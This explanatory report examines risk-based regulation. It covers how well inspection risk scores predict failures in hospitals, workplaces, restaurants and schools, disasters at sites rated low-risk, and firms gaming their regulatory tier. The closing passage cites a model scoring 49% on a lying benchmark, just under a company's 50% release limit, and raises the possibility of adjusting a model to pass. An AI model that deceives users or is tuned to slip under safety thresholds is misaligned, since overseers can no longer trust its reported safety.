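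Hospitals with one more star had 0.35 times the odds of an Inadequate rating (95% interval 0.16 to 0.77) and 0.23 times the odds of Requires Improvement or worse (0.12 to 0.44). If the CQC had inspected only the 80 lowest-scoring of the 262 hospitals, 70 of them (87.5%) would have been poor performers, compared with an expected 72% if it had chosen 80 at random.

However, only 14 of the 30 Inadequate hospitals were among those 80. Patients were better at recognising excellent hospitals, and all six Outstanding ones scored above average. Perhaps patients can't see some of the worst problems. *Consumer Reviews and Regulation* (2024) similarly reports that online reviews of New York restaurants were informative about the hygiene that customers experience directly but much less so about other aspects of hygiene. Hospitals could also plant favourable reviews if the CQC began to use them, though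 Griffiths and Leaver expect the volume of comments to limit the effect.

### Workplace inspections in the United States

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) chose some of its inspections at random, which allowed a different kind of test. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) used these inspections to find out how many injuries an inspection prevents. The inspection programme covered workplaces with high injury rates between 2001 and 2010, as Johnson and colleagues explained in a 2017 conference paper. About 13,000 workplaces were eligible for a random inspection, according to an Arnold Ventures grant summary, *RCT of Occupational Health and Safety Administration (OSHA) workplace inspections*.

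On average, an inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries at a workplace over the next five years, a 9% reduction. The researchers then used machine learning to estimate which workplaces would benefit most. OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces with the largest predicted reduction. It could have prevented nearly as many by inspecting those with the most predicted injuries.

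In Black and Baldwin's example of Scatterco and Millco, a regulator that picked the riskier company wasted most of its money. At OSHA, picking the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have prevented nearly as many injuries as picking those where inspections would prevent the most. That is encouraging for ordinary risk scores, but the results are estimates, since OSHA used neither rule. The workplaces also all had high injury rates to begin with, so the results may not apply to workplaces that looked safe.

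OSHA's existing method relied on employer-reported injury rates. According to The Regulatory Review's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* (2013), targeting by this rate alone sent inspectors to many fully compliant firms. It also missed dangerous firms that reported injuries inaccurately or whose hazards had not yet seriously hurt anyone. In The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024), the later study's researchers urge OSHA to adopt machine learning.

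### Restaurant inspections

In 2015 Chicago's health department began using a statistical model to help decide which restaurants to inspect first. *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* (Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic, 2019) describes the original test. The developers trained the model on 17,075 routine inspections and used it to reorder another 1,637 from September and October 2014. With the new schedule, inspectors would have found critical violations, which pose an immediate health hazard, about seven days earlier on average. The first half of the schedule contained 69% of the restaurants with such a violation, compared with about 50% in a random order.

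The city published its code, so Kannan and colleagues could examine the model's weights. The inspector was the most influential predictor. The city had sorted its inspectors into six groups, and the strictest group reported critical violations on 41% of visits, compared with about 2% for the most lenient. Under the model's weights, a restaurant linked to the strictest group had about 17 times the odds of a violation as an otherwise identical restaurant linked to the most lenient. A critical violation at the last inspection raised the odds by only about half.

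*Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections* (Singh, Shah and colleagues, 2021) compared results at restaurants that more than one group of inspectors had visited, and found that the difference came from the inspectors rather than from strict inspectors having dirtier restaurants. The model was therefore largely putting strict inspectors' visits first. A real department could hardly do this, because the strict inspectors would have to rush through their visits while their colleagues waited. Some of the seven-day gain may be illusory.

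Some of the improvement was probably real, though. Singh and colleagues kept each group's daily number of visits the same and used the model only to reorder visits within the group. In their simulations, inspectors still found violations earlier than under the original schedule. This reordering also treated parts of the city more equally than the developers' reordering had, though less equally than the original schedule.

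It is hard to say whether the model helped once the city adopted it. Kannan and colleagues reasoned that if routine visits caught problems sooner, inspectors responding to complaints should find fewer. Instead, violation rates rose in both kinds of inspection after 2015. But better training may have made inspectors stricter, and the mix of restaurants had changed, so the rise doesn't show that the model failed.

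Boston tested its models on inspections that hadn't happened yet. *Crowdsourcing City Government* (2016) describes a contest that Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues helped to run, in which entrants used nearly 35,000 inspection records and Yelp reviews to predict violations. The organisers collected 36 final algorithms before inspectors visited 364 restaurants as usual over the next six weeks. The researchers estimated that a top algorithm could raise inspectors' productivity by 30% to 50%. Entrants couldn't have fitted their algorithms to the new results, so this was a better test than Chicago's. But the organisers used the same 364 inspections to pick the winners, so the best performers probably had some luck.

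The most practical test comes from *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2022). The researchers gave inspectors in an unnamed city department lists of restaurants from three sources: the inspectors' own predictions, a simple average of each restaurant's past violations, and a complex model that also used Yelp data. The restaurants the algorithms picked had over 50% more violations than those the inspectors picked. The simple average did nearly as well as the complex model.

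The department gained little from this, because inspectors were only half as likely to visit a restaurant that an algorithm recommended as one they had ranked highly themselves. The researchers checked whether inspectors had good reasons, such as shorter journeys or more serious violations elsewhere, and found little evidence that they did. The inspectors' choices also affected which restaurants had inspection results, though the researchers doubt that this explains the whole difference. Of the 29 inspection departments they interviewed, those that had tried sophisticated models had since moved to simpler methods.

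### Why some scores did better

The health studies' conclusions are very different, partly because the studies address different questions. The table below presents their published counts in a comparable form. "Poor" means rated Requires Improvement or Inadequate, and "selected" means the score would have given the site priority.

| Score | Failure to be found | Share of sites selected | Failure rate among selected sites | Failure rate among all sites | Share of failures found |
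|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Monitoring, bands 1–3 | Poor trusts | 49% | 78% | 80% | 48% |
| Intelligent Monitoring, band 1 | Inadequate trusts | 26% | 22% | 13% | 46% |
| General practice model, predicted below Good | Poor practices | 4% | 47% | 15% | 12% |
| Patients' reviews, lowest 80 hospitals | Poor hospitals | 31% | 88% | 72% | 37% |
| Patients' reviews, lowest 80 hospitals | Inadequate hospitals | 31% | 18% | 11% | 47% |

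Patient reviews and Intelligent Monitoring, the tool the reviews were meant to improve on, each identified just under half of the Inadequate hospitals. Intelligent Monitoring flagged a smaller share of sites to do so, although its figure comes from only 13 trusts and the most favourable cut-off. The reviews were clearly better only at separating poor hospitals from good ones.

The general practice model was better at identifying which practices to visit first than at predicting exact ratings, and a regulator often needs only the former. Allen and colleagues judged its predictions to be little better than chance because they tested it on exact ratings. Inspectors would have found poor care at nearly half of the 232 practices that the model placed below Good, about three times the usual rate. The researchers fitted and tested the model on the same practices, which slightly overstates its accuracy.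 A regulator that visited only those 232 would also have missed 88% of the poor practices.

The choice of outcome probably explains some of the differences. Past violations are a natural guide to future violations because inspectors record the same thing both times. CQC inspectors talk to patients, so it isn't surprising that patients' reviews predict some of their ratings. The outcome for Intelligent Monitoring was harder to predict, because the system used figures such as waiting times and death rates, while the inspectors' judgement also covered kindness and leadership. Each prediction was also for a whole trust, which might contain both good and bad hospitals.

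Fresh data may also help. The patients' reviews were at most 90 days old, while the CQC updated Intelligent Monitoring about every five months. But the general practice indicators still produced a useful short list, even though they were more than two years old for some practices.

Complicated weighting seems to matter less than one might expect. The patients' score and the restaurant score that nearly matched the complex model were both plain averages. Equal weights did badly in Intelligent Monitoring, but that system combined about 150 very different indicators, many of which may have had little to do with the final rating.

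The restaurant models also had feedback, because their designers used thousands of past inspections to choose the weights. The CQC chose its hospital indicators by consultation, and Allen and colleagues recommend testing any new set against past ratings before using it. A model can also learn the wrong patterns from feedback, as happened in Chicago. Kannan and colleagues add that an inspector sent to a restaurant early may guess that it has a high score and look harder for violations, which would make the prediction come true.

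These explanations are tentative. The scores differ in so many ways that nobody can isolate the effect of one feature by comparing them.

### Are the inspectors right?

All these tests except the OSHA study treat the inspector's finding as the truth. Boyd, Addicott and colleagues (2016), in *Are inspectors' assessments reliable?*, asked 286 CQC inspectors to rate ten short descriptions of hospital services, taken from real reports. One description was rated Good by 93% of them, while another split them between Requires Improvement (51%) and Good (48%). Overall agreement was fairly high, at 0.79 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the researchers estimated that groups of five would reach 0.85. But the inspectors all read the same text, whereas on a real visit they also have to find the evidence and may not all find the same things.

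Inspectors can also agree with each other and still be wrong about safety. Henderson, Gurol-Urganci and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Regulatory Maternity Unit Ratings With Clinical Outcomes*, compared the CQC's ratings of 156 maternity units with the outcomes of 501,719 births. Severe complications affected 1.2% of mothers and 4.3% of newborns in Outstanding units, 1.3% and 4.0% in Good units, and 1.0% and 3.4% in units with the two lower ratings. The differences were not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the type of unit and the mothers' health and circumstances.

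The ratings may still have some value. They cover more than medical outcomes, about a third of them were more than a year old when the study period began, and a bad rating may have pushed some units to improve. But these figures don't support choosing an Outstanding maternity unit in the hope of avoiding complications. The evidence on restaurants is mixed. Singh and colleagues cite a study from the Seattle area in which restaurants with low inspection scores were more likely to have outbreaks of illness, and another from Miami-Dade County that found no such link.

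Inspectors' errors can make a risk score look better or worse than it is. If inspectors disagree at random, even a perfect score will seem to make mistakes, so Intelligent Monitoring may have been slightly better than it looked. If the score contains the inspectors' biases, it will look too good, as in Chicago. OSHA's injury counts avoid this problem, but they depend on employers to report injuries honestly.

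### Common failures and rare disasters

Tests like these are uncommon. When Griffiths and colleagues examined Intelligent Monitoring, they knew of no earlier peer-reviewed assessment of its predictions, although the CQC had been publishing the scores for more than two years. In a 2019 review of the international literature on risk-based regulation, Jeroen van der Heijden also found that the evidence on its performance was thin. One reason is that researchers need inspection results from sites with low risk scores. The CQC produced these by visiting every trust, and OSHA did so by choosing some workplaces at random. A regulator that exempts its most trusted sites from inspection, as England once did with its top-rated schools, stops collecting the evidence it needs to check whether it judged them correctly.

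The failures in these tests were also common. Inspectors found poor care at 80% of the hospital trusts and 15% of the general practices, and critical violations in 14% of the restaurant inspections used to train Chicago's model. The catastrophes that California's SB 53 is meant to prevent would be far rarer. A score that predicts dirty kitchens may be of little use for predicting them, because their causes can be quite different, just as a factory where nobody slips may still have a tank that could explode.

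Predictions of rare events are also much harder to test. Suppose a score correctly separates high-risk sites, which have a 2-in-10,000 chance of disaster each year, from low-risk sites, which have a 1-in-10,000 chance. A regulator that follows 10,000 sites in each group for a year should expect two disasters in the high-risk group and one in the low-risk group. But there is about a 39% chance that the low-risk group will have at least as many disasters as the high-risk group, and the score would then appear to have failed even though it is correct and useful.

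## What happens to hazards placed in the lowest tier?

Black and Baldwin (2012) wrote two papers, both called *When risk-based regulation aims low*, on what to do about low-risk sites. They observe that low-risk firms and activities tend to make up most of the regulated population, while regulators focus, at least at first, on the high risks.

Regulators have several reasons to monitor hazards in the lowest tier. Small risks add up when there are thousands of them. Some low ratings will be wrong, and others will go out of date. The public may also reject the regulator's priorities. *Driving priorities in risk-based regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2016) recounts how Ireland's Environmental Protection Agency first categorised the risks from septic tanks on operational grounds, but concerns about political accountability overrode that approach in 2012 and 2013.

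In their second 2012 paper, Black and Baldwin propose a framework for choosing how to deal with low risks. Its central matrix, the Good Regulatory Intervention Design, classifies sites by the nature of the risk and the nature of the firm. Suppose two warehouses have the same low score. One stores cardboard, while the other stores solvents and scores low only because its manager is careful. An occasional leaflet may be enough for the cardboard warehouse, but someone should visit the solvent warehouse when the manager leaves. Under the framework, agencies also review their own performance, asking whether their method is right as well as whether they followed it. Environment agencies commissioned the work, and the Irish agency has used it, according to REF's *Risk based regulation*, a case study from Britain's national assessment of university research.

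Black and Baldwin argue that "low risk" means "low priority". A regulator that puts a site in the bottom tier has decided to spend its time elsewhere and has to justify that decision. It hasn't established that the site is safe, although the owner and the neighbours may well think it has.

### Why a wrong low rating tends to last

Inspectors usually correct a risk rating that is too high when they visit the site. But they rarely visit a site whose rating is too low, so nobody collects the evidence that would raise the rating.

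Suppose a regulator mistakenly places 50 harmless sites in its high tier and 50 hazardous sites in its low tier. It visits every high-tier site once a year, while complaints lead it to one in twenty of the misplaced hazards each year. After one year it has corrected all 50 of the ratings that were too high but only two or three of those that were too low. After five years, about 39 of the original hazards are still in the low tier. If another five low-tier sites became hazardous each year, the number of misplaced hazards would rise towards 100, the level at which complaints would uncover hazards as fast as new ones appeared.

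The regulator's own records would also be misleading. After the first year, they would contain about 20 ratings that were too high for every one that was too low, even though the method had made both mistakes equally often. Officials learning from these records would probably conclude that they had been too strict.

Random checks would correct some of this bias. But England relied mainly on statistics and complaints to monitor its best schools for eight years before resuming routine inspections.

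### England's exempt schools

In 2012 the Department for Education exempted state schools with the top grade, Outstanding, from routine visits by Ofsted, the schools inspectorate. It wanted to reduce the burden of inspection and give successful schools more freedom. According to Ofsted's *A return to inspection* (2022), inspectors could still visit if a school changed substantially, for instance by taking on another age group, or if a risk assessment raised concerns. The assessments used data on schools' performance and staffing, along with complaints. In 2018/19 Ofsted inspected 11% of the exempt schools.

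About 3,900 schools were Outstanding when the exemption began. Some 1,400 of them kept the grade until the exemption ended in 2020 because nobody inspected them. By then, 43% of the 3,400 exempt schools had gone at least ten years without a graded inspection. In 2021/22, Ofsted gave 371 of the formerly exempt schools a graded inspection, on average more than 13 years after their last one. The table below compares the results with those of inspections during the exemption, when Ofsted could inspect an exempt school only if it had concerns or the school had changed.

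| Result | Inspections during the exemption (about 2,900) | First graded inspections afterwards (371) |
|---|---|---|
| Still Outstanding | 29% | 17% |
| Good | 51% | 62% |
| Requires Improvement | 16% | 17% |
| Inadequate | 4% | 4% |

A school that falls from Outstanding to Good is hardly a hazard. The 21% that fell further are more worrying, as are the 3%, or about 11 schools, where inspectors found ineffective arrangements for keeping children safe. Ofsted had assessed the risk at these schools many times without ever finding enough concern in the data to inspect them.

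The schools that had raised no concerns did no better than those Ofsted had identified as risks, which suggests that its risk assessments failed to pick out the weaker schools. The assessments may have worked better than the table suggests, because its columns are not strictly comparable. Schools inspected after the exemption had gone longer without a visit and faced a newer inspection framework with more emphasis on the curriculum. The earlier inspections included several kinds of visit, and some schools had more than one.

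Ofsted started with the schools it had left longest, so the 371 schools were not a random sample either. In the last year before the government abolished overall grades, 40% of the formerly exempt schools that inspectors visited kept the top grade, according to Schools Week's *More outstanding schools keep top Ofsted grade*. Ofsted had no clear explanation for the higher share, though it thought events it had held for Outstanding schools might have helped. Applying the first year's results to every exempt school would have exaggerated the decline.

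Whittaker's *Four in five 'outstanding' schools lose top Ofsted grade* quotes Amanda Spielman, then the chief inspector, as saying the results showed that "removing a school from scrutiny does not make it better". That is true, but the results don't show that the exemption made schools worse. About a fifth of the exempt schools had last been graded under a lighter regime used between 2006 and 2009, so some may never have met the later standard. Others may have declined early in the period and begun to recover. Nobody can tell, because inspectors didn't visit them in between.

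The schools' 13-year-old top grade had certainly lost much of its value, since a parent who used it to choose one of them was no less likely to get a weak school than one who ignored it. Among the primary schools in the sample, 21% were now below Good, compared with 10% of all primary schools at their latest inspection. For secondary schools, the figures were 21% and 20%.

### Ka Loko dam, Hawaii

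A school that declines unnoticed can still recover. In other cases, a site kept its low-risk rating until it failed, and official investigators then worked out how it had come to be rated that way.

Ka Loko dam, which held back a plantation reservoir on the Hawaiian island of Kauai, broke on 14 March 2006, releasing almost 400 million gallons of water and killing seven people. The dam had a low-hazard rating. Dam regulators use "hazard" to mean the damage a breach would cause, regardless of how likely a breach is. Godbey (2007), in *Report of the Independent Civil Investigation*, traced the rating to the US Army Corps of Engineers, which had assessed Hawaii's dams under a 1972 law. The Corps inspected about 60 high-hazard dams but not Ka Loko. The state took charge of dam safety in 1987 but never changed the rating.

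Hawaii law required officials to inspect every dam at least once every five years, but they never inspected Ka Loko. The state employed the equivalent of one and a half people on dam safety, while the national association of dam regulators recommended six and a half for a programme of that size. The staff sensibly gave priority to high-hazard dams but had no time left for the others.

Several people noticed problems anyway. A 1984 study questioned the dam's stability because water was seeping out at its base. In late 1997, earth filled the emergency spillway during work to create building plots around the reservoir. The spillway is the channel that carries away excess water before it can flow over the dam and erode it. A county engineer had already documented illegal earthmoving there, and the county had ordered it to stop, but the engineer was called to the mayor's office and told to drop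 the matter. In 1998 a local resident warned the landowner, James Pflueger, that the spillway seemed to be under 8 to 10 feet of new fill. State officials wrote to Pflueger three times between 1999 and 2001 to ask for help in arranging an inspection, but they never carried one out.

Godbey found no sign that the Corps had broken its own procedures, but he concluded that the rating was a mistake. The Ka Loko rating was therefore a rule error, unless people moved into the path of a flood after the Corps had rated the dam, which would make it a drift error. Godbey recommended reviewing the definitions and reclassifying dams when circumstances change. The rule had another weakness, because a rating that measures only the consequences of a breach would have stayed the same even though the loss of the spillway made a breach more likely.

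A high-hazard rating would probably have helped. Godbey thought that trained inspectors would "surely" have noticed the missing spillway, and the owner would have needed an emergency plan. But the state hired consultants to inspect high-hazard reservoirs between 1993 and 1998, and the spillway was still open for most of that period, so an inspector would have had to come back after 1997 to find it missing. The state would then have had to make an uncooperative owner dig it out. Godbey also couldn't exclude internal erosion as the cause of the breach, although water flowing over the top was more likely.

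Ka Loko's later history suggests that a correct hazard rating does not ensure that a dam is repaired. Hawaii reassessed its dams' hazard ratings between 2007 and 2011 by modelling what each breach would do, according to *Dam Safety Report FY23*, from the state's land department (DLNR). Pflueger pleaded no contest to felony reckless endangerment. Yet Civil Beat's *More Than 40% Of Hawaii Dams In Poor Or Unsatisfactory Condition* (2019) found Ka Loko, by then rated high hazard, still in poor condition and largely unrepaired.

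### West Fertilizer, Texas

On 17 April 2013 a fire at the West Fertilizer Company in West, Texas, set off its store of ammonium nitrate fertiliser. The explosion killed 12 emergency responders and three members of the public and injured more than 260 people, according to *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016) by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB). It also damaged more than 150 buildings outside the site, according to the CSB's later *Status Change Summary*.

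Two federal programmes could have required the company to manage this danger systematically, but both relied on lists of chemicals that omitted ammonium nitrate. One was a standard from OSHA, the workplace regulator, for processes involving highly hazardous chemicals. The other was an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) programme for preventing accidental releases. The EPA programme did cover the plant's tanks of anhydrous ammonia, another fertiliser, as Texas Farm Bureau's *Federal report released on West Fertilizer explosion* explains, and those tanks withstood the blast.

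OSHA inadvertently left ammonium nitrate off its list, even though the chemical's properties qualified it, according to the CSB findings in Safety News Alert's *Multiple failures including by regulators led to explosion that claimed 15 lives*. That oversight can't explain why it stayed off, because OSHA considered adding it in the late 1990s and shelved the idea in 2001, as the CSB records in *West Preliminary Findings*. In 2002 the CSB identified 167 earlier incidents with reactive chemicals, including an explosion at an ammonium nitrate manufacturer, and urged both agencies to widen their rules. Neither had done so when the plant exploded.

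This is the clearest rule error of the four disasters. An inspector could have applied both lists correctly and still placed no duties on the most dangerous material at the site. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses omits the mushroom app in the same way. There was also some drift, because the town had grown towards the plant, with no zoning rules to stop it. By 2013, schools, a nursing home and an apartment block were close enough for the blast to damage them.

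The lists affected what people knew as well as what they had to do. The CSB found that the plant's staff and the emergency responders were more aware of the dangers of ammonia than those of ammonium nitrate. Being less aware of a chemical's dangers is especially dangerous for firefighters, who have to decide whether to fight a fire or get away from it.

Listing the chemical would probably have reduced the harm. The company kept its fertiliser in wooden bins. In *Chemical Safety Board to Vote on Final Report*, the CSB argued that stronger rules from either agency would address conditions that probably led to the disaster, including building materials and the lack of fire suppression. An owner could fix these defects without predicting when a fire would start.

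Even so, a rule alone might not have been enough. An OSHA standard on explosives already covered the storage of ammonium nitrate. According to DTN's *OSHA Shortfalls Seen in West, Texas* (2016), the CSB found no evidence that OSHA had ever cited the company under the relevant part of the standard, and couldn't establish whether anyone had inspected the plant for compliance with it. As late as 2014, the fertiliser industry reported that staff were largely unaware the standard applied to them.

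The Agricultural Retailers Association objected to bringing retail fertiliser sites under OSHA's chemical process standard, which it said would cost more than $100 million and make no one safer. Replacing wooden bins is a much smaller demand than meeting that standard, which was written for manufacturers and may be a poor fit for a farm shop. Although the disaster had exposed the error in the rules, EPA left ammonium nitrate out of its revised rules in January 2017. Six years later, according to the CSB's *Status Change Summary* (2023), EPA told the CSB that it intended to evaluate the chemical for inclusion in a future action.

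### Northern Rock, England

In September 2007 Northern Rock, a mortgage bank based in Newcastle, suffered the first run on a British bank's retail deposits since Victorian times, according to the House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Fifth Report*. The committee mainly blamed the directors, whose business model relied too heavily on wholesale funding, which is money borrowed in financial markets rather than from savers. When lending in those markets stopped, the bank could not replace the loans.

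Northern Rock's regulator, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), had classed it as a high-impact firm, so it recognised that the bank's failure would be serious. But about 18 months before the run on the bank, an FSA panel decided that it should receive the lightest form of supervision and lengthened the gap between major reviews from two years to three, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* (2008). The FSA's internal auditors later found that supervisors had held only eight meetings with the bank between January 2005 and August 2007. According to Moore's *The blame game* (2008), it was also the only high-impact firm without a risk mitigation programme, the FSA's list of problems for a firm to fix.

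The Treasury extended guarantees to Northern Rock's creditors and looked for a buyer, but no private bidder could raise enough money, according to the National Audit Office (2009). The government nationalised the bank on 22 February 2008. By then, state support had reached about £25.3 billion, according to the tribunal in *Northern Rock Applicants v Andrew Caldwell and HM Treasury*. Much of that support consisted of loans, so the figure is the amount at stake rather than the final loss.

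The evidence mainly points to an error in how the FSA applied its scheme. The scheme could have given a large bank with risky funding close attention, but staff misjudged Northern Rock and then supervised it badly. According to *FSA admits Northern Rock failures and launches reforms*, the auditors found that the team paid too little attention to the bank's business model as markets worsened, that managers did not check the team's work properly, and that key meetings went unrecorded. The auditors placed the case at the extreme end of the spectrum, so it may be weak evidence of how well the FSA rated other banks.

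The rules were also partly at fault. Baldwin and Black point out that before the crisis, bank regulators thought it enough to watch each bank's stability separately, and did not recognise the danger from the connections between banks. Even a panel that followed this approach carefully might have missed how quickly trouble elsewhere could cut off Northern Rock's funding.

Keeping the old two-year review cycle would not by itself have prevented the run on Northern Rock, because the next major review would have been due in early 2008, several months after the run. A stricter rating could have helped only if supervisors had used the time between reviews to make the bank change its funding. The longer cycle has still attracted a lot of criticism, and Accountancy Age's *FSA bosses grilled over Northern Rock* reported that Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, called the three-year gap inadequate.

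They had a reason to try. At the same hearing, the MP Michael Fallon asked why the FSA had done nothing when it had known for two years about the bank's extreme dependence on loans from other banks. Sants replied that nobody could have foreseen the combination of events. In a statement carried by Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority moves to enhance supervision*, he accepted that supervision had fallen below an acceptable standard but left open whether better work would have changed the outcome. He had an obvious interest in leaving that open, but even with a different rating, supervisors would still have had to persuade or force a profitable bank to give up its business model during a boom.

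### Silicon Valley Bank, California

Silicon Valley Bank's tier depended largely on its size. After Congress relaxed the law in 2018, the Federal Reserve reduced its requirements for most banks with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets. It put Silicon Valley Bank's parent company in Category IV, the least strict of its four categories for large banks. The Fed examined the results in its *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (April 2023).

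The bank roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, from $71 billion to more than $211 billion. Until 2021 it belonged to a group of smaller regional banks with lighter supervision. Even after it moved up, transition periods delayed some of the tougher requirements. Its first Fed stress test, which simulates how a bank would cope with a severe downturn, would not have come until 2024.

Total assets were a poor proxy for the danger. Technology companies and their investors supplied much of the bank's money, and about 94% of its deposits were above the insurance limit, so these customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. The bank had also bought long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. Customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day, but regulators closed it that morning. The Federal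 Deposit Insurance Corporation first estimated the cost to its insurance fund at about $20 billion.

This was a rule error, because the bank belonged in Category IV under the Fed's definition. Rapid growth made the error worse, since the bank changed faster than the requirements did. Banks can also stay below a size threshold on purpose, but the Fed's account doesn't depend on this bank having done so.

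The Fed estimated that under its older liquidity rule, the bank would have been about 9% short of the easily sold assets it needed in December 2022 and about 17% short in February 2023. It would have had to hold more of them or change its funding. That might have prevented the panic, but it could hardly have stopped the run once it began. Customers withdrew or tried to withdraw $142 billion, about 85% of all deposits, which is far more than the monthly outflow such rules are designed to cover.

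An earlier stress test might not have helped Silicon Valley Bank, because the Fed's severe scenario for 2022 assumed very low short-term interest rates, and the bank's problem was rising rates. Supervisors already knew about many of its weaknesses. It had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. Michael Barr, the Fed official who led the review, argued that the lighter rules had also made supervisors less assertive. If he was right, the bank's placement in a lower tier did harm beyond removing requirements, though this is harder to prove than a shortage of liquid assets.

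### How much four disasters can prove

The table gives the most likely explanation in each case. The last column is a judgement, since nobody can rerun the event with a different rating.

| Disaster | Light treatment | Main error | Would a better tier have changed the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ka Loko | Low-hazard rating, no inspections | Rule, possibly drift | Probably, if the state had also forced a repair |
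| West Fertilizer | Ammonium nitrate on neither list | Rule | Probably |
| Northern Rock | Lightest supervision | Application | Not by itself |
| Silicon Valley Bank | Lightest large-bank category | Rule, made worse by drift | Possibly |

Someone had noticed the danger in every case, so missing data explain less of this than one might expect. A resident had seen the buried spillway, the CSB had counted earlier chemical accidents, and both banks' supervisors knew about weaknesses in the business. This knowledge changed the tier too late or not at all. A low tier seems to do harm both by reducing the number of people who look for a hazard and by giving those who find one less reason to act. More inspections would mainly help with finding hazards.

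These cases can't show how often low ratings go wrong. Officials usually investigate after a disaster, so they produce detailed histories of sites that failed and almost none of sites that didn't. The *Dam Failure and Incident Investigation Guide*, written mainly for US state dam officials, recommends investigating failures that cause deaths, large evacuations or high economic losses, and suggests considering failures of low-hazard dams that could offer useful lessons. Such investigations are a good way to learn how dams fail, but they leave out the low-hazard dams that have stood safely for a century. The four disasters above are an even more selective group, because each is well known partly for the light treatment that preceded it.

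Even a complete list of disasters could mislead someone judging whether a regulator put sites in the right tiers. Suppose a regulator has 9,000 low-tier sites, each with a 1-in-10,000 chance of disaster a year, and 1,000 high-tier sites, each with five times that chance. Over ten years, it should expect nine disasters in the low tier and five in the high tier. Almost two-thirds of the disasters would happen at low-tier sites even though every site was sorted correctly. Judging the sorting therefore requires knowing how many sites are in each tier, just as judging AI risk tiers from incident counts requires knowing how many systems are in each.

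Investigators also know the outcome, which makes the warning signs look more obvious than they were. After the Ka Loko dam broke, the Army Corps and state officials inspected 54 dams around Hawaii and found at least one harmful condition at every dam they visited on Kauai. If one of those dams had failed instead, an investigator could have found a neglected defect there too.

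## Do regulated firms manipulate their tier?

Officials or legislators chose the lenient treatment in all four of those disasters. But in many schemes the regulated firm supplies the figures or makes the first decision about its own tier, and a lower tier saves it money. Researchers have found that banks respond to this incentive, mostly by lawful means. There is much less evidence on AI, and most of it consists of low counts that nobody can interpret with confidence.

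A firm can reach a lower tier in four ways.

| Route | Example | Lawful? |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting a measured quantity around the reporting date | A bank closes contracts in late December and opens new ones in January | Usually |
| Staying just under a threshold | A bank stops growing at $9.9 billion when new duties start at $10 billion | Yes |
| Misreporting an indicator | A nursing home leaves a resident's fall out of its records | Not if it is deliberate |
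| Choosing a favourable reading of the definition | An employer decides that its hiring software merely assists its staff | Usually, if the reading is reasonable |

A bank that closes contracts in December and reports the smaller total has told the truth, but a bank that keeps the contracts and knowingly reports them as closed has committed fraud. Either bank could end up in too low a tier, so the public may be equally exposed in both cases. The regulator needs a better rule to deal with the first bank and an investigator to deal with the second.

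### Banks at the end of the year

Supervisors score the world's largest banks on how much damage each bank's failure would do to the financial system. Banks with high enough scores become global systemically important banks, or G-SIBs, and must fund themselves with extra capital, which is shareholders' money that can absorb losses. The score depends mostly on the bank's balance sheet at the end of the year, so a bank can cut its score by shrinking for a few days around that date, a practice known as window dressing.

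Behn, Mangiante and colleagues (2022), in *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest*, found that systemically important banks reduce a range of activities at year-end, which lowers their capital requirements. The reductions were larger at banks with more to gain and at banks whose balance sheets were easier to adjust. According to Investment Executive, researchers who compared EU banks' year-end scores with estimates for the other quarters concluded that a few banks appeared to have avoided being designated global systemically important banks in some years.

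A bank's customers may do less business over the holidays, so a dip in December doesn't prove window dressing. *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* (2024), a working paper from the Basel Committee, the international body of bank supervisors, addresses this with a difference-in-differences design. The method compares the change in a group with a strong incentive to the change over the same period in a group with a weaker one. In *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework*, a summary of the research, Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024) attribute to the G-SIB rules about half of the year-end fall in over-the-counter derivatives, which are contracts that banks agree privately with their customers and each other. The part they attribute to the rules came to between 3% and 5% of total global activity a year, measured by the contracts' face value.

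A supervisor who treated the whole dip as manipulation would therefore have overstated the manipulation by a factor of two. A reduction of 3% to 5% is also modest and matters mainly for banks near a boundary between tiers.

Window dressing also affects banks that don't do it. The European Central Bank (ECB, 2023) calls the evidence for the practice solid and points out that the scores are relative, so some banks gain and others lose. Suppose there are only two banks, each with 100 units of some activity. If one cuts its activity to 80 on the last day of the year, its share of the total falls from 50% to 44% and the other's rises to 56%, even though the second bank has changed nothing.

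Some AI tiers are harder to adjust this way. The $500 million test in California's SB 53 uses annual revenue, which a company can't reduce by shrinking for a week.

### Just below the line

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed new duties on American banks with more than $10 billion in assets and further duties on those with more than $50 billion. *Differential Bank Behaviors around the Dodd-Frank Act Size Thresholds* (Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, 2018) found that banks just below these thresholds grew more slowly than other banks after the act. Silicon Valley Bank, however, grew rapidly through its thresholds.

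A bank that slows its growth to stay below the threshold files no false report, and it really is smaller. If size is a good proxy for danger, the threshold has done some good by discouraging banks from becoming more dangerous, but if size is a poor proxy, the bank can stay below the threshold and still add risks that total assets don't capture.

Threshold avoidance is easier to detect across many firms than in a single one. With many firms, researchers can look for bunching, where unusually many fall just below the line and unusually few just above it. There are too few AI developers for this. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes how the AI company xAI committed in August 2025 not to release a model that lied more than 50% of the time on the MASK honesty test. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. Gallagher, who writes for the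 Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, presents the score as part of a pattern of weak commitments. But some models will land just under a limit by chance, and one score isn't enough to tell whether xAI adjusted the model or the test until the model passed.

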